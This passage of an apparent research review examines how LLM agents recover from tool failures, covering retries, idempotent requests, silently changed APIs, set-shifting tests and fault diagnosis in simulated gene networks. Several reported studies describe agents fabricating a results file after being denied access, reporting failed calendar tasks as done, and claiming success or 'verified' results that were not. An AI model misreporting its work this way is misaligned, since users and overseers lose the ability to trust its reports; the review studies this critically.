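The paper's main evidence comes from a smaller experiment with 200 tasks and five models. Each failed agent got either a hint about the fault or ten more rounds without a hint. Hints raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 77.5% with hints and 53.5% with more rounds.

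So information helped these agents much more than time did, but the comparison changed more than what the agents knew about the fault. Without hints, the prompt allowed only one retry per failed tool. If that limit also applied in the extra rounds, the agents could not use the added time to retry a tool more than once. The hints also seem to have included advice on repairs, since other instructions in the benchmark mention fields that a hint requires and hints that call for reformatting a value. An agent that succeeds after such advice may have already known what was wrong but not how to fix it.

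The prompt can also include a label that names the type of fault but gives no repair procedure. Giving agents only that label, with the same limit on retries, would better test whether they fail because they can't diagnose the fault.

Woo and colleagues found a similar benefit from guidance when they reran part of ToolMaze with open models. The guidance again combined a diagnosis with an instruction. Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed 3% of tasks with temporary errors without guidance and 43% when their software detected errors and added notes, which for these errors said that a retry should work. The software had to infer the type of fault from the wording, and a version that was always given the type scored 17 to 19 points higher on explicit errors. Neither version made a measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

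These results suggest that a lack of diagnosis is one likely cause of failure, but not clearly the main one. ToolMaze's transient errors practically contained the diagnosis, and Claude still failed to recover from many of them until the prompt changed.

### Why the first retry differs from the fourth

Suppose half of a tool's errors are permanent and half are transient, and the two kinds look the same. Each retry has an 80% chance of clearing a transient error. The first retry then works 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time, so it is well worth one call.

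If the first retry fails, the chance that the error is transient falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, so a second retry works only 13% of the time. A third works 3% of the time and a fourth 0.6%. By then the agent can learn almost nothing more by retrying, and nearly any other remedy is more likely to work.

This assumes that each retry is an independent test. If an outage lasts ten minutes, four retries in ten seconds amount to one test, while a fifth after fifteen minutes could be worthwhile. Programmers therefore usually make the program wait longer before each retry. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents that run on small models, by default retries temporary errors up to three times, with waits that start at about a second and roughly double. It does not retry errors that it classifies as unrecoverable.

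Some agents keep going well past this point. In a small test, Woo and colleagues had two Qwen models fetch data from a service that refused them access. Without added guidance, the models made 7.7 and 3.8 requests on average, over six tasks each. In a third to a half of the runs, they wrote a results file anyway, with contents they must have made up.

Loops of identical calls may be rarer than this suggests. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, between 12.5% and 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, included at least three consecutive calls to one tool after the failure. Only 0.8% to 1.8% included that many calls with identical arguments. Most of these runs were attempts with changed arguments, or perhaps ordinary work, such as creating three folders. The study has no figure for how often such runs occur when nothing fails. A timeout in these trials also occurred only once, so an agent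 that would have repeated a failing call forever usually got its answer on the second try.

### When the retry itself does harm

As with the timed-out order for a spare part, a retry can do damage if the first call went through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) covers a harder case, in which checking first doesn't show whether a retry is safe. An agent asks a service to do something once, such as publish a software release, and the call times out. A lookup then returns "not_found". The request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without showing up in the lookup yet. Retrying completes the job in the first case and duplicates it in the other two.

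The agent sees the same thing in all three cases, so it has to choose an action that is safe whichever cause is present. One such action is to retry with the original *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Liu and colleagues count a retry without that key as justified only if the evidence establishes that the first request has ended and had no effect. They score a retry with neither safeguard as unsupported, even if it works by luck.

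Each decision's result is calculated under all three causes to separate luck from judgement. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, retried with the correct key in all 40 trials when it saw no other key. When the prompt also included an incorrect key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it used the correct one in only 10 of 40 trials. In 11 it used the incorrect key, which would have worked under one cause and created a duplicate under the other two. In the remaining 19 it left the matter unresolved. When the incorrect key was instead labelled "Alternative key string", the model used the correct key in 39 of 40 trials.

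Neither label changed the situation, so Luna chose its remedy partly by surface wording, as some agents did with Xu and Wu's error texts. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose the correct remedy every time.

Checking the state of the world before retrying is often a better way to diagnose a failure than retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a program that does this check before it lets an agent retry, which greatly reduced duplicates and kept success high. The safeguard is sensible, but because the check is built into the program, a good result doesn't show that the agent would have checked on its own.

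### Telling a test from a habit

ToolMaze's explicit errors would become a proper swap if both conditions returned the same message, such as "Internal Server Error". But a script that retried once and then switched tools would still do well, so the experimenter would also need to record each step after the error and change what a retry is worth.

The record should include the exact call, the time since the last attempt, the reply, and any other probes available at that moment. The experimenter can then save the run after each reply and continue it many times, varying the next result.

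| What the experimenter changes | If the retry is a test | If the retry is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| The same error comes back once, twice or three times | Another retry becomes less likely each time | The agent keeps retrying, or stops at the same count in every task |
| The retry returns a new error, such as "Tool Permanently Removed" | The agent acts on the new information | The agent retries again |
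| The documentation says that outages last a second, or a day | The agent retries soon in the first case, and waits or switches in the second | The number and timing of retries stay the same |
| A retry could place a second order, and a status check is free | The agent checks first | The agent retries first |

The third comparison is the most informative because the error and the tools stay the same and only how useful a retry is changes. A script with a fixed limit of three retries would pass the first comparison if the experimenter looked at only one task, but it would fail this one. An agent's explanation, such as "this may be temporary, so I'll try again", is much weaker evidence, because a model can write that sentence before every retry regardless of what the last one returned.

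The record also has to include retries that the agent didn't make. If a framework such as *EffGen* has retried the call three times before the model sees an error, the agent's first retry is the fourth overall, and an agent that knows this has good reason to skip it.

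## Tools that change without any visible sign

An agent can also fail without getting an error that would prompt it to retry. Suppose an online calendar keeps an event's participants in a field named "attendees". An agent fills in that field, and the calendar saves the event with all its participants. The developers then rename the field "guests". The next time the agent schedules an event, it fills in "attendees" again. The calendar accepts the request but ignores the old field, so it saves the event with no participants, and the agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

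In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around changes like this one. An agent with a fixed repertoire should keep making the call that used to work, while an agent that is trying to get people invited has a reason to check whether the call still works.

Real services often accept requests they can't carry out. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned an error in all 111 cases where a request broke a rule written in a form software could check. They failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule existed only as a sentence in the documentation. In one search for people by job level, "vp" found 28,417 people and "vice_president" found none, with no error either time. An agent that gets an empty list can't tell whether nobody matches or the service didn't recognize the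 term.

### The same task with different experience

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In some cases a field or a permitted value had a different name. In others a number kept its range but changed its meaning, so priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Both versions returned "accepted" whether the call was right or out of date. The agent could search the current documentation at any time and could look up what the service had stored.

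Agents with *valid experience* had just done a similar task on the same version of the tool they would use in the final task, and agents with *out-of-date experience* had done one on the other version. A third group had no experience. All three groups did the same final tasks, and each change was tested in both directions, from either version to the other. An earlier task counted only if the agent got it right.

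| Where the agent could find the current rule | Success: no experience | Success: valid | Success: out-of-date | Searched documentation first: no experience | Searched documentation first: out-of-date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (documentation gave only a number's range) | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
| Documentation (meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
| Documentation (names of fields or values) | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
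| The tool's definition, already in front of the agent | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |

The figures are averages over six models, none of them among the strongest available now.

The fall from 63% to 23% in the top row is mostly because the agents without experience were luckier, not more careful. They had to guess what the number meant. They were always right when January was month 1, and succeeded in 40% of runs when it was month 0. Each change was tested in both directions, so a guess was right about half the time, while out-of-date experience was always wrong. The experienced agents also had a good reason for their choice, because the user's earlier request had included the rule, for example that priority 4 was the highest "for this service".

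In that condition, an agent could discover the change only by reading back what the service had stored. About a third did so, whether they had no experience (33%), valid experience (32%) or out-of-date experience (30%). Experience gave the agents a wrong starting point, but it didn't make them much less likely to check their results.

The bottom row is much stronger evidence that agents follow routine. The tool's definition listed "guests", and agents without experience used it. Agents with out-of-date experience still made their first call in the old form in 69% of runs, even though using the listed field would have taken no extra calls. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, presumably by repeating their earlier call, so the discrimination score for repeating it is about 0.31. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the field it had used was no longer in the definition and used it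 anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

The effect also grew with experience. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 46% of runs after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten.

### Agents that read back their results

Agents that checked their results nearly always recovered. In 97 runs where the definition or documentation contained the answer, the agent began with a call in the old form and then read back the stored state, and 94 of these runs succeeded. In another 184, the agent began the same way but read nothing back, and 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every write and always succeeded. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never read back a write, and they succeeded in 5%, 35% and 38% of runs, respectively. With complete documentation, the agent reported the task as done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

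Agents can read back what they wrote as a matter of routine. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent read back its result. The share of agents that read back their next write rose from 30% to 84%, and success rose from 46% to 88%. These agents had no new reason to suspect a change and seem to have copied the check along with the call. Succeeding after a silent change is therefore weak evidence of goal-sensitive search, because a script that always writes, reads back and corrects would also succeed.

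The researchers also tried several ways of prompting agents to check. These results are for agents with out-of-date experience and complete documentation.

| What the researchers added | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice that the service had changed | 50% | 3.9 |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing | 29% | 4.0 |
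| The same instruction at the end of the user's request | 99% | 3.7 |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |
| A reply to every write that included the stored object | 79% | 4.6 |

When the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation, contained the instruction to search, agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, although it applied to every request. One model's reasoning included the line "I already know the format from the previous search". Moving the same words next to the request made every agent search, so the agents were able to look things up and use what they found.

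Reading the documentation helped only if it contained the answer. When the documentation gave only a number's range, telling the agent to read it left success at 25%. Telling the agent to check the result raised success to 69%, but took 10.6 calls per task.

### When reusing an old call is reasonable

Looking up a tool before every use would waste effort if tools rarely changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) traced the histories of 515 Model Context Protocol servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%. The histories covered 9,273 versions, or about 18 per server, and some of the changes only reworded a description. So a tool must be very unlikely to change between two requests in the same conversation, though it is much more likely to have changed if the agent is relying on notes from months ago.

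The figures from *Experience Rot* can be used to estimate roughly when a lookup is worthwhile. The instruction next to the request added 0.63 calls per task when nothing had changed, and raised success by 54 percentage points when something had. If a failed task does as much harm as 100 wasted calls, the lookup is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds 0.63 / (0.54 × 100), or about 1.2%. An agent that skips lookups within a conversation may well be right to do so, even though skipping them lowered its success in the half of the experiment where the service had changed.

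This defence doesn't apply to the agents that already had the new field name. They could have used it without a lookup, and it would still have been correct if the service hadn't changed, so the old name was never the better choice.

Agents can also be poor at choosing what to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six notes from earlier work, one of which warned against reusing a certain discount. A newer record had withdrawn the warning. When the agent could check the sources of two notes, it checked the warning's source in 17.0% of episodes, compared with 33% for random picks. With four checks, it did so in 88.7%, compared with 67% for random picks. In the main experiment, every agent whose own checks turned up the newer record acted on it.

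These agents used all their checks, so they weren't avoiding checks to save effort. They seem to have treated a firmly worded warning as settled and used their limited checks on other notes. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note didn't clearly change which notes they checked. A one-sentence rule to prefer checking notes that limit a possible action did clearly change their choices in a set of notes where the outdated limit concerned the most tempting option.

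Agents can fail to use information in plain view for other reasons too. In Engländer, Althammer and colleagues' *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs on one benchmark, but used the command in only 0.5%. The model may have failed to react to something unexpected, or it may have treated the command as a way of cheating.

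### A silent failure is not a block

When the calendar returns "accepted", the agent has no sign that anything needs fixing, so repeating the old call isn't a choice of the wrong remedy. Most of *Experience Rot* therefore measures whether agents monitor their results, and provides little evidence about how they would diagnose a failure they had noticed. Li and colleagues found the same limit with real services, where models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired none.

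Xu and colleagues came closest to a visible block when the calendar's reply included the stored event with an empty list of participants. About three quarters of the agents that had used the old form then corrected the mistake. In 59 of the 77 failed runs, the reply showed the wrong result, but the agent didn't write again.

Even so, the symptom had only one possible cause. An experimenter could turn this into an obstacle swap by making the list come back empty for one of two reasons, either that the field has a new name or that an administrator has barred outside guests. The documentation would show which reason applied. The agent should correct the field if it was renamed, and tell the user about the rule if guests are barred.

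### The Einstellung effect

People also keep using familiar methods when better ones are available, which psychologists call the *Einstellung effect*, from the German for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, used puzzles of this kind:

- **Practice:** With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, measure 100. The solution is 127 − 21 − 3 − 3, and several more puzzles work the same way.
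- **Critical problem:** With jars of 15, 39 and 3, measure 18. The practised method still works, but 15 + 3 is quicker.
- **Extinction problem:** With jars of 14, 39 and 8, measure 6. The practised method gives 9, and only 14 − 8 works.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both critical problems, which the practiced method also solves. After one practice problem, only 22% did. But 89% of the students with one practice problem solved the extinction problem, where the practiced method fails. Everyone with five or ten practice problems solved it too, but only 43% of those with 40 did. The groups had only about 14 students each, but the pattern suggests that people hold on to a familiar method much longer when it is merely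 slow than when it fails.

Chess players do something similar. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices positions that resembled a well-known checkmate. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

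Xu and colleagues note that the agents' behaviour resembles the Einstellung effect but don't claim that it has the same mechanism. The comparison is also uneven, because a student can do the sum and see that the practised method gives 9 units instead of 6, whereas the calendar's reply gave no sign of the failure. Many agents failed after one earlier task, while most students coped with ten, but this doesn't show that the agents are more rigid than people. On the other hand, a student has to invent the new method, while some of the agents only had to copy a field name from the definition.

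### When the old tools visibly stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests what agents do when a familiar tool starts returning failures. It borrows from a card-sorting task in which psychologists change the sorting rule without telling the player. An agent arranges meetings over 90 turns with three groups of five tools. All 15 tools look for a free time slot and take the same inputs, but only one group works at any moment. The others return only a failure notice.

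Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and then group B took over. At turn 40, Ye saved the session and continued it in three branches. B kept working in the control, A started working again in the second branch, and C worked for the first time in the third. Because the branches share the same history up to turn 40, the control shows how the agent would have continued without the change. The second and third branches each split again at turn 65. Ye repeated this procedure 16 times for each model.

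Ye calculated *set-shifting accuracy* by taking the share of tool-group calls that went to the working group in each period after a change, then multiplying those shares together. An agent that makes half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.25. Ye also recorded how often the agent completed the task, which required at least one call to the working group, and how often it used the same combination of groups on every turn of a period.

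| Model | Completed: B keeps working | Completed: A works again | Completed: C works for the first time | Periods with one unchanging routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 9% |

Every model did worst when it had to find a group that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 did best in that branch, but its set-shifting accuracy was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek, because it usually found the working group but kept calling the others as well. That is sensible if extra calls have little downside and any group may fail next. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test and completed 99% of turns after the change to C.

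The models that failed did so for different reasons. DeepSeek had settled on B before the change in 12 of its 16 runs. In those runs, whenever it missed the working group after the change, it had gone back to B, as we would expect from an outdated habit. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so in most runs it had no habit to give up and was bad at finding the group that worked.

The bare failure notice was also ambiguous. In one run, MiMo concluded that no morning slots were free, when the tools it had called were broken. MiMo could still draft an invitation because another tool had already returned some afternoon times. An agent in that position may have little reason to try more tools, although the scoring counts the turn as a failure.

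Ye gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek a clearer message that identified the tool as temporarily unavailable. Their accuracy barely changed, though there were only a few runs. The word "temporarily" may also have given them a reason to retry the tool on the next turn.

A direct instruction worked much better for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. Ye told the agents to keep using the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's hardly changed and Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently recognise a failure and switch. But the instruction gave them a routine that suits this test, so following it is not evidence that they worked out what had changed.

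Some stronger models adapt to visible failures without such help. In Toh, Majumder and colleagues' *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), tools have meaningless names such as "fn_3d8a", and the benchmark reassigns some of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes with this change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 90%. Toh and colleagues found that agents tended to recover by trying one tool after another, even when they could have deduced the new names from what they already knew. A fixed rule to try every tool would also get an agent past an outdated call.

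## Hidden faults that produce the same abnormal readings

Trial and error can also repair a system without revealing what was wrong with it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to name a hidden fault as well as repair it, and scored the two separately.

The agents work on simulated networks of 20 genes with invented names such as G012, so they can't look anything up. The genes and three outside signals together determine three readings. Each network has one fault: a gene stuck at high activity, a gene stuck at low activity, or a signal that never switches off. An agent sees the readings and their healthy ranges, but not which genes affect which. It can run up to 31 experiments, in which it blocks, dampens or boosts genes or switches signals on, and sees the resulting readings. It must then name the fault before it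 can submit a repair for testing.

Each gene's activity is a number between 0 and 1. The simulation recalculates it, with a little random noise, until the network settles:

s_i = σ(β(Σ_j w_ij s_j + c_i + b_i))

Here w_ij is how strongly gene j raises or lowers gene i's activity, c_i is the effect of any signals on gene i, and b_i is its own tendency to be active. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gene responds. A change in one gene therefore spreads to others, and a second change elsewhere can cancel its effect on the readings.

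### Two faults, one set of readings

Suppose that gene A activates gene B, and that B raises a reading. The reading will be too high if A is stuck high, because A then overdrives B. It will also be too high if B itself is stuck high. An intervention overrides a stuck gene, so these experiments would have the following effects on the reading:

| Experiment | If A is stuck high | If B is stuck high |
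|---|---|---|
| None | Too high | Too high |
| Lower A | Falls | Stays too high |
| Lower B | Falls | Falls |
| Raise B | Rises further | No change |

Lowering A and raising B are discriminating experiments. Lowering B isn't, but it can repair the reading under either fault.

Gogleva and colleagues knew how each network was wired, so they could insert every possible fault and simulate every available intervention. They counted a fault as a rival if it would have produced initial readings within 0.10 of the real fault's. An experiment was discriminating if it would make at least one reading differ by more than 0.10 between the real fault and a rival. The 60 networks fell into three groups.

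| Networks | Rivals to the real fault | Agents' diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | 31% |
| 39 | Experiments could rule out every rival | 30% |
| 7 | No experiment could rule out at least one rival | 12% |

In the last seven networks, even an ideal investigator would have had to guess between the fault and a rival, because no experiment could tell them apart. An agent whose timeout looks the same whatever it tries has the same problem. Of the 39 networks in the middle row, 24 needed only one experiment to rule out every rival, and the other 15 needed more.

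Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the agents could have identified the cause in 53 of the 60 networks. That number is probably too high, because the agents didn't know the wiring. If A raised the reading directly as well as through B, lowering A would bring the reading down under either fault. To tell the faults apart, the agent would have to know how far the reading should fall under each. It might not be able to work that out from its results, because several networks can fit the same small set of experiments.

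In the 14 networks without rival faults, only the real fault fits the initial readings, but more than two thirds of the diagnoses were still wrong. Each wrong diagnosis named a fault that would have produced clearly different readings from those the agent saw. Rival faults therefore can't explain these mistakes. The agents apparently didn't know what readings the faults they named would produce.

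### A repair that leaves the fault in place

*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper about the simulation, reproduces one session in full. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 blocked genes in groups of five to see which groups mattered, then tested genes one at a time. After 21 experiments, it named G012 as stuck high. It then blocked G012, and every reading returned to its healthy range. But the actual fault was G018, which was stuck low, and blocking G012 had compensated for it.

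This happened often. The table gives average scores on the 20 medium-difficulty networks. An agent got half credit for a diagnosis that named the right component but the wrong type of fault.

| Agent | Repair | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
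| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Script that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |
| No intervention | 15% | Not applicable |

Newer models have superseded all seven of these. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as active, but also lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the stronger Fable 5.2. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and DeepSeek and Qwen have newer versions. The exact scores may also change because, according to a note added to *LUCA* in November 2026, later fixes to the simulation affect some results.

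Repair is easier than diagnosis partly because several interventions may work, while only one diagnosis is correct. The agents could also find a repair before they named the fault. Gogleva and colleagues made them commit to a diagnosis first so that they couldn't find a repair by trial and error and then infer the fault from it. But the experiments before the diagnosis also ran on the faulty network, and the agents could compare each result with the healthy ranges. If blocking a gene brought the readings back to normal, the agent already had its repair. The script in the table did little more than try each gene, and it succeeded at repair more often than three of the language models.

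This may also have encouraged wrong diagnoses. In the two-gene example, an agent that lowers B and sees the reading return to normal may well name B as the stuck gene, although it could be A.

The agent can switch signals on but not off, so when the fault is a signal that never switches off, the agent can only compensate for it. The instructions suggested blocking the genes that the signal acts on.

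A compensating repair isn't evidence of a fixed repertoire either, because an agent whose goal is to get normal readings doesn't need to know the cause once it has found something that works. But the instructions listed finding the fault as the first goal, so agents that gave wrong diagnoses failed at part of their task.

The experiment is also not a complete obstacle swap, because each network contained only one fault. Nobody can therefore calculate a discrimination score or a pair score for the repairs. An experimenter could run a complete swap on the same simulator by inserting the real fault in one session and its rival in another. The swap would use only pairs in which no single repair fixes both faults, unlike the pair in the two-gene example.

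### Evidence that did not change the diagnosis

In 43 of the networks, at least one experiment could rule out a rival fault. In these networks, 24.1% of the experiments that agents chose before making a diagnosis could do this, compared with 19.2% if they had chosen at random. The difference was fairly consistent across networks but small, perhaps partly because an agent can't easily pick such an experiment when it doesn't know which faults are rivals or how the genes are connected.

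In 91% of the sessions on these networks, the agents ran at least one discriminating experiment before they named a fault, yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. The evidence was usually simple, since 97% of the sessions included a discriminating result from changing just one component. It also came early enough to follow up, as the agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first such result.

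The 91% doesn't show that agents looked for this evidence. If about one experiment in five is discriminating, ten chosen at random will include at least one discriminating experiment 88% of the time. One such result may also not be enough, because it might rule out one rival and leave another.

Gogleva and colleagues describe a session in which the agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what would be expected from the real fault than from a fault in G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments, named G008 anyway, and then repaired the network. None of the three results met the researchers' own threshold for a discriminating experiment, which weakens the example. A clear refutation came only after the agent had committed itself, when one reading was 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008.

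Signal faults were even harder to diagnose. A signal that is always on can produce the same readings as a gene that is stuck high. An agent can tell them apart by switching the signal on, which should change nothing if it is already on. The real fault was a signal in eight networks, which language models worked on in 56 sessions. The agents ran this test before making a diagnosis in 36 of them, but only one session earned any credit, for naming the right signal with the wrong type of fault. The test is less decisive for the agent than for someone who knows the wiring, because a lack of change could also mean that the signal has little effect on the readings.

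### Testing a gene in both directions

Agents were much more likely to find the fault if they had pushed the faulty component both up and down. They named the fault correctly in 71% of the 156 sessions where they pushed the component both ways, 4% of the 156 where they pushed it only one way, and none of the 108 where they left it alone. The three groups ranked in the same order for every model, although some of the groups were tiny.

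This test might help because a gene that is stuck high should respond when the agent lowers it but hardly at all when the agent raises it, while a healthy gene will often respond to both. The agent can look for that pattern without knowing the rest of the network, so it avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what each fault would do.

However, an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it both ways, so the test may result from a good hypothesis rather than lead to one. An experimenter could check this by requiring some agents to test every suspected gene in both directions before naming a fault. If those agents did better, the requirement would be useful troubleshooting advice, but it would also give agents a routine for finding the fault without much reasoning about causes.

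When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions within each model, diagnoses were correct in 26% of those with more experiments than usual and 29% of those with fewer. This doesn't show that extra experiments are useless, because agents may run more of them when a network is confusing and stop early when the answer is obvious.

### Replaying the same investigation

To find out why the evidence had so little effect, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models evidence from earlier sessions and varied how much help came with it. They started with 69 single results, each shown with two possible faults and the reading that each fault predicted. All seven models picked the right fault at least 97% of the time. Most also did well at deciding whether to keep a working hypothesis, though in about a quarter of cases DeepSeek V3.1 dropped a hypothesis that the result supported.

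The models were worse at recognising when a result could not identify the fault. On another 43 results, the two predictions differed by less than the random noise in the readings, so the right answer was "undetermined". The models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise chose a fault, usually the one whose prediction was slightly closer to the reading.

The next tests used complete records from 43 sessions, with a median of 22 experiments each. Opus 4.6 had produced all but one of the records. The first version listed both possible faults and the readings expected under each fault for every experiment. The second listed only the faults. The third listed neither the faults nor the expected readings, so the model had to name the fault from the record alone.

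| Model | Faults and predictions | Faults only | Record only | The model's own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

The models could evidently find the important result in a long record when they were given the predictions for each fault. Without the predictions, some did hardly better than chance at choosing between the two faults. The researchers saw the same drop with records that Qwen 3.5 had produced. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble working out what each possible cause implies.

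That fits the mistakes on the 14 networks without rivals, but the models may reason badly about how a fault spreads, or the records may not contain enough to reconstruct the wiring. Supplying the predictions could have helped with either problem. The researchers calculated them from the true wiring, so they gave the models information about the network and also saved them some reasoning. Giving the models a diagram of the network without the predictions would help to separate these explanations. If they then did well, the missing information about the network was the main problem.

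The models also had little room to work, because their answers could be at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. A typical record has 22 experiments with three readings each, so predicting every reading under two faults would mean working out 132 numbers.

Qwen named the fault from scratch in 77% of cases but picked the right one out of two in only 53%, even though the second task should be easier. Being given both faults may have led Qwen to compare them badly instead of using a better method, such as looking for a gene that responded in only one direction.

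The last two columns suggest that the choice of experiments mattered too. GPT-4o found the fault in 9% of its own sessions on these networks and in 37% of the records from the Claude models. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 12% and 42%. Opus 4.6, which read mostly its own records, scored 58% both times. The weaker models therefore failed partly because they gathered poor evidence, though running more experiments didn't seem to help.

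### The gap in newer models

Newer models also find repairs that they can't explain. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had fallen. With 15 experiments, an agent had to choose among about 25 controls, recommend a fix and explain the cause. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra recommended a working fix for 50% of the systems, and for 41% it also explained the cause correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 managed 39% and 17%. Across all twelve models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

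To pass, an agent's account had to identify a measurement that marked the hidden cause, pick out the misleading measurements, and state which way each relevant control worked. An agent could therefore understand the main cause and still fail. But the fixes alone are weak evidence of understanding, because a script that ranked the controls by how closely they tracked the output, then tested them in that order, fixed 51% of the systems. Astra averaged 53% over three runs, though the script had the advantage of keeping all its data, while the agents had to rely on notes between turns.

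*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether knowing the cause would help. In one task, an agent controls a simulated robot arm that has to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. When a cube stops as the arm lowers it, the cube may have reached the bottom of the box or hit the lid. Opus 5.5 noticed that the cube kept stopping, assumed it had reached the bottom, and let go. It then reported success with the cubes still on the lid. On such visually subtle tasks, telling it to check every part of the goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%.

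Xie and colleagues also restarted agents from failed first attempts at tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. Knowing the hidden cause raised Opus 5.5's recovery rate from 43% to 93% and GPT-6 Astra's from 29% to 71%. Also telling them how to fix the problem added little. This is better evidence that diagnosis limits agents than the ToolBench-X experiment, where the hints seem to have mixed the cause with advice on repairs. Even here, diagnosis and repair are hard to separate completely, because knowing the cause can make the fix obvious, as when an agent learns that a box has a lid it must remove.

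### Contrary evidence in failed runs

Agents also leave evidence unused on more ordinary tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of several agents working together, mostly to answer questions by searching the web or writing code. For each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure and for any evidence that contradicted it before the failure became visible.

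Such evidence appeared in 68 runs, or 72%, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, for example, an agent that was supposed to check distances to gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form. In these runs, a change of remedy was therefore poor evidence that an agent had revised its belief about the cause.

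The study included only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Suppose 100 runs contain such evidence. The agents act on it in 60 runs and succeed in 55 of those, and they ignore it in the other 40 and fail every time. They act on the evidence in only 5 of the 45 failures, or 11%, even though they act on it in 60% of all runs. Wang and colleagues' figure of 7 out of 68 is about 10%, so it is compatible with agents that usually act on such evidence.

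The labels are also uncertain. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its labels agree with those of human annotators. It rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs. In 88 runs that people had already labelled, it placed the start of the trouble within one step of their label 59% of the time, though they had been looking for the decisive mistake, which may not be the earliest. An annotator that knows a run failed may also spot the warning signs more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

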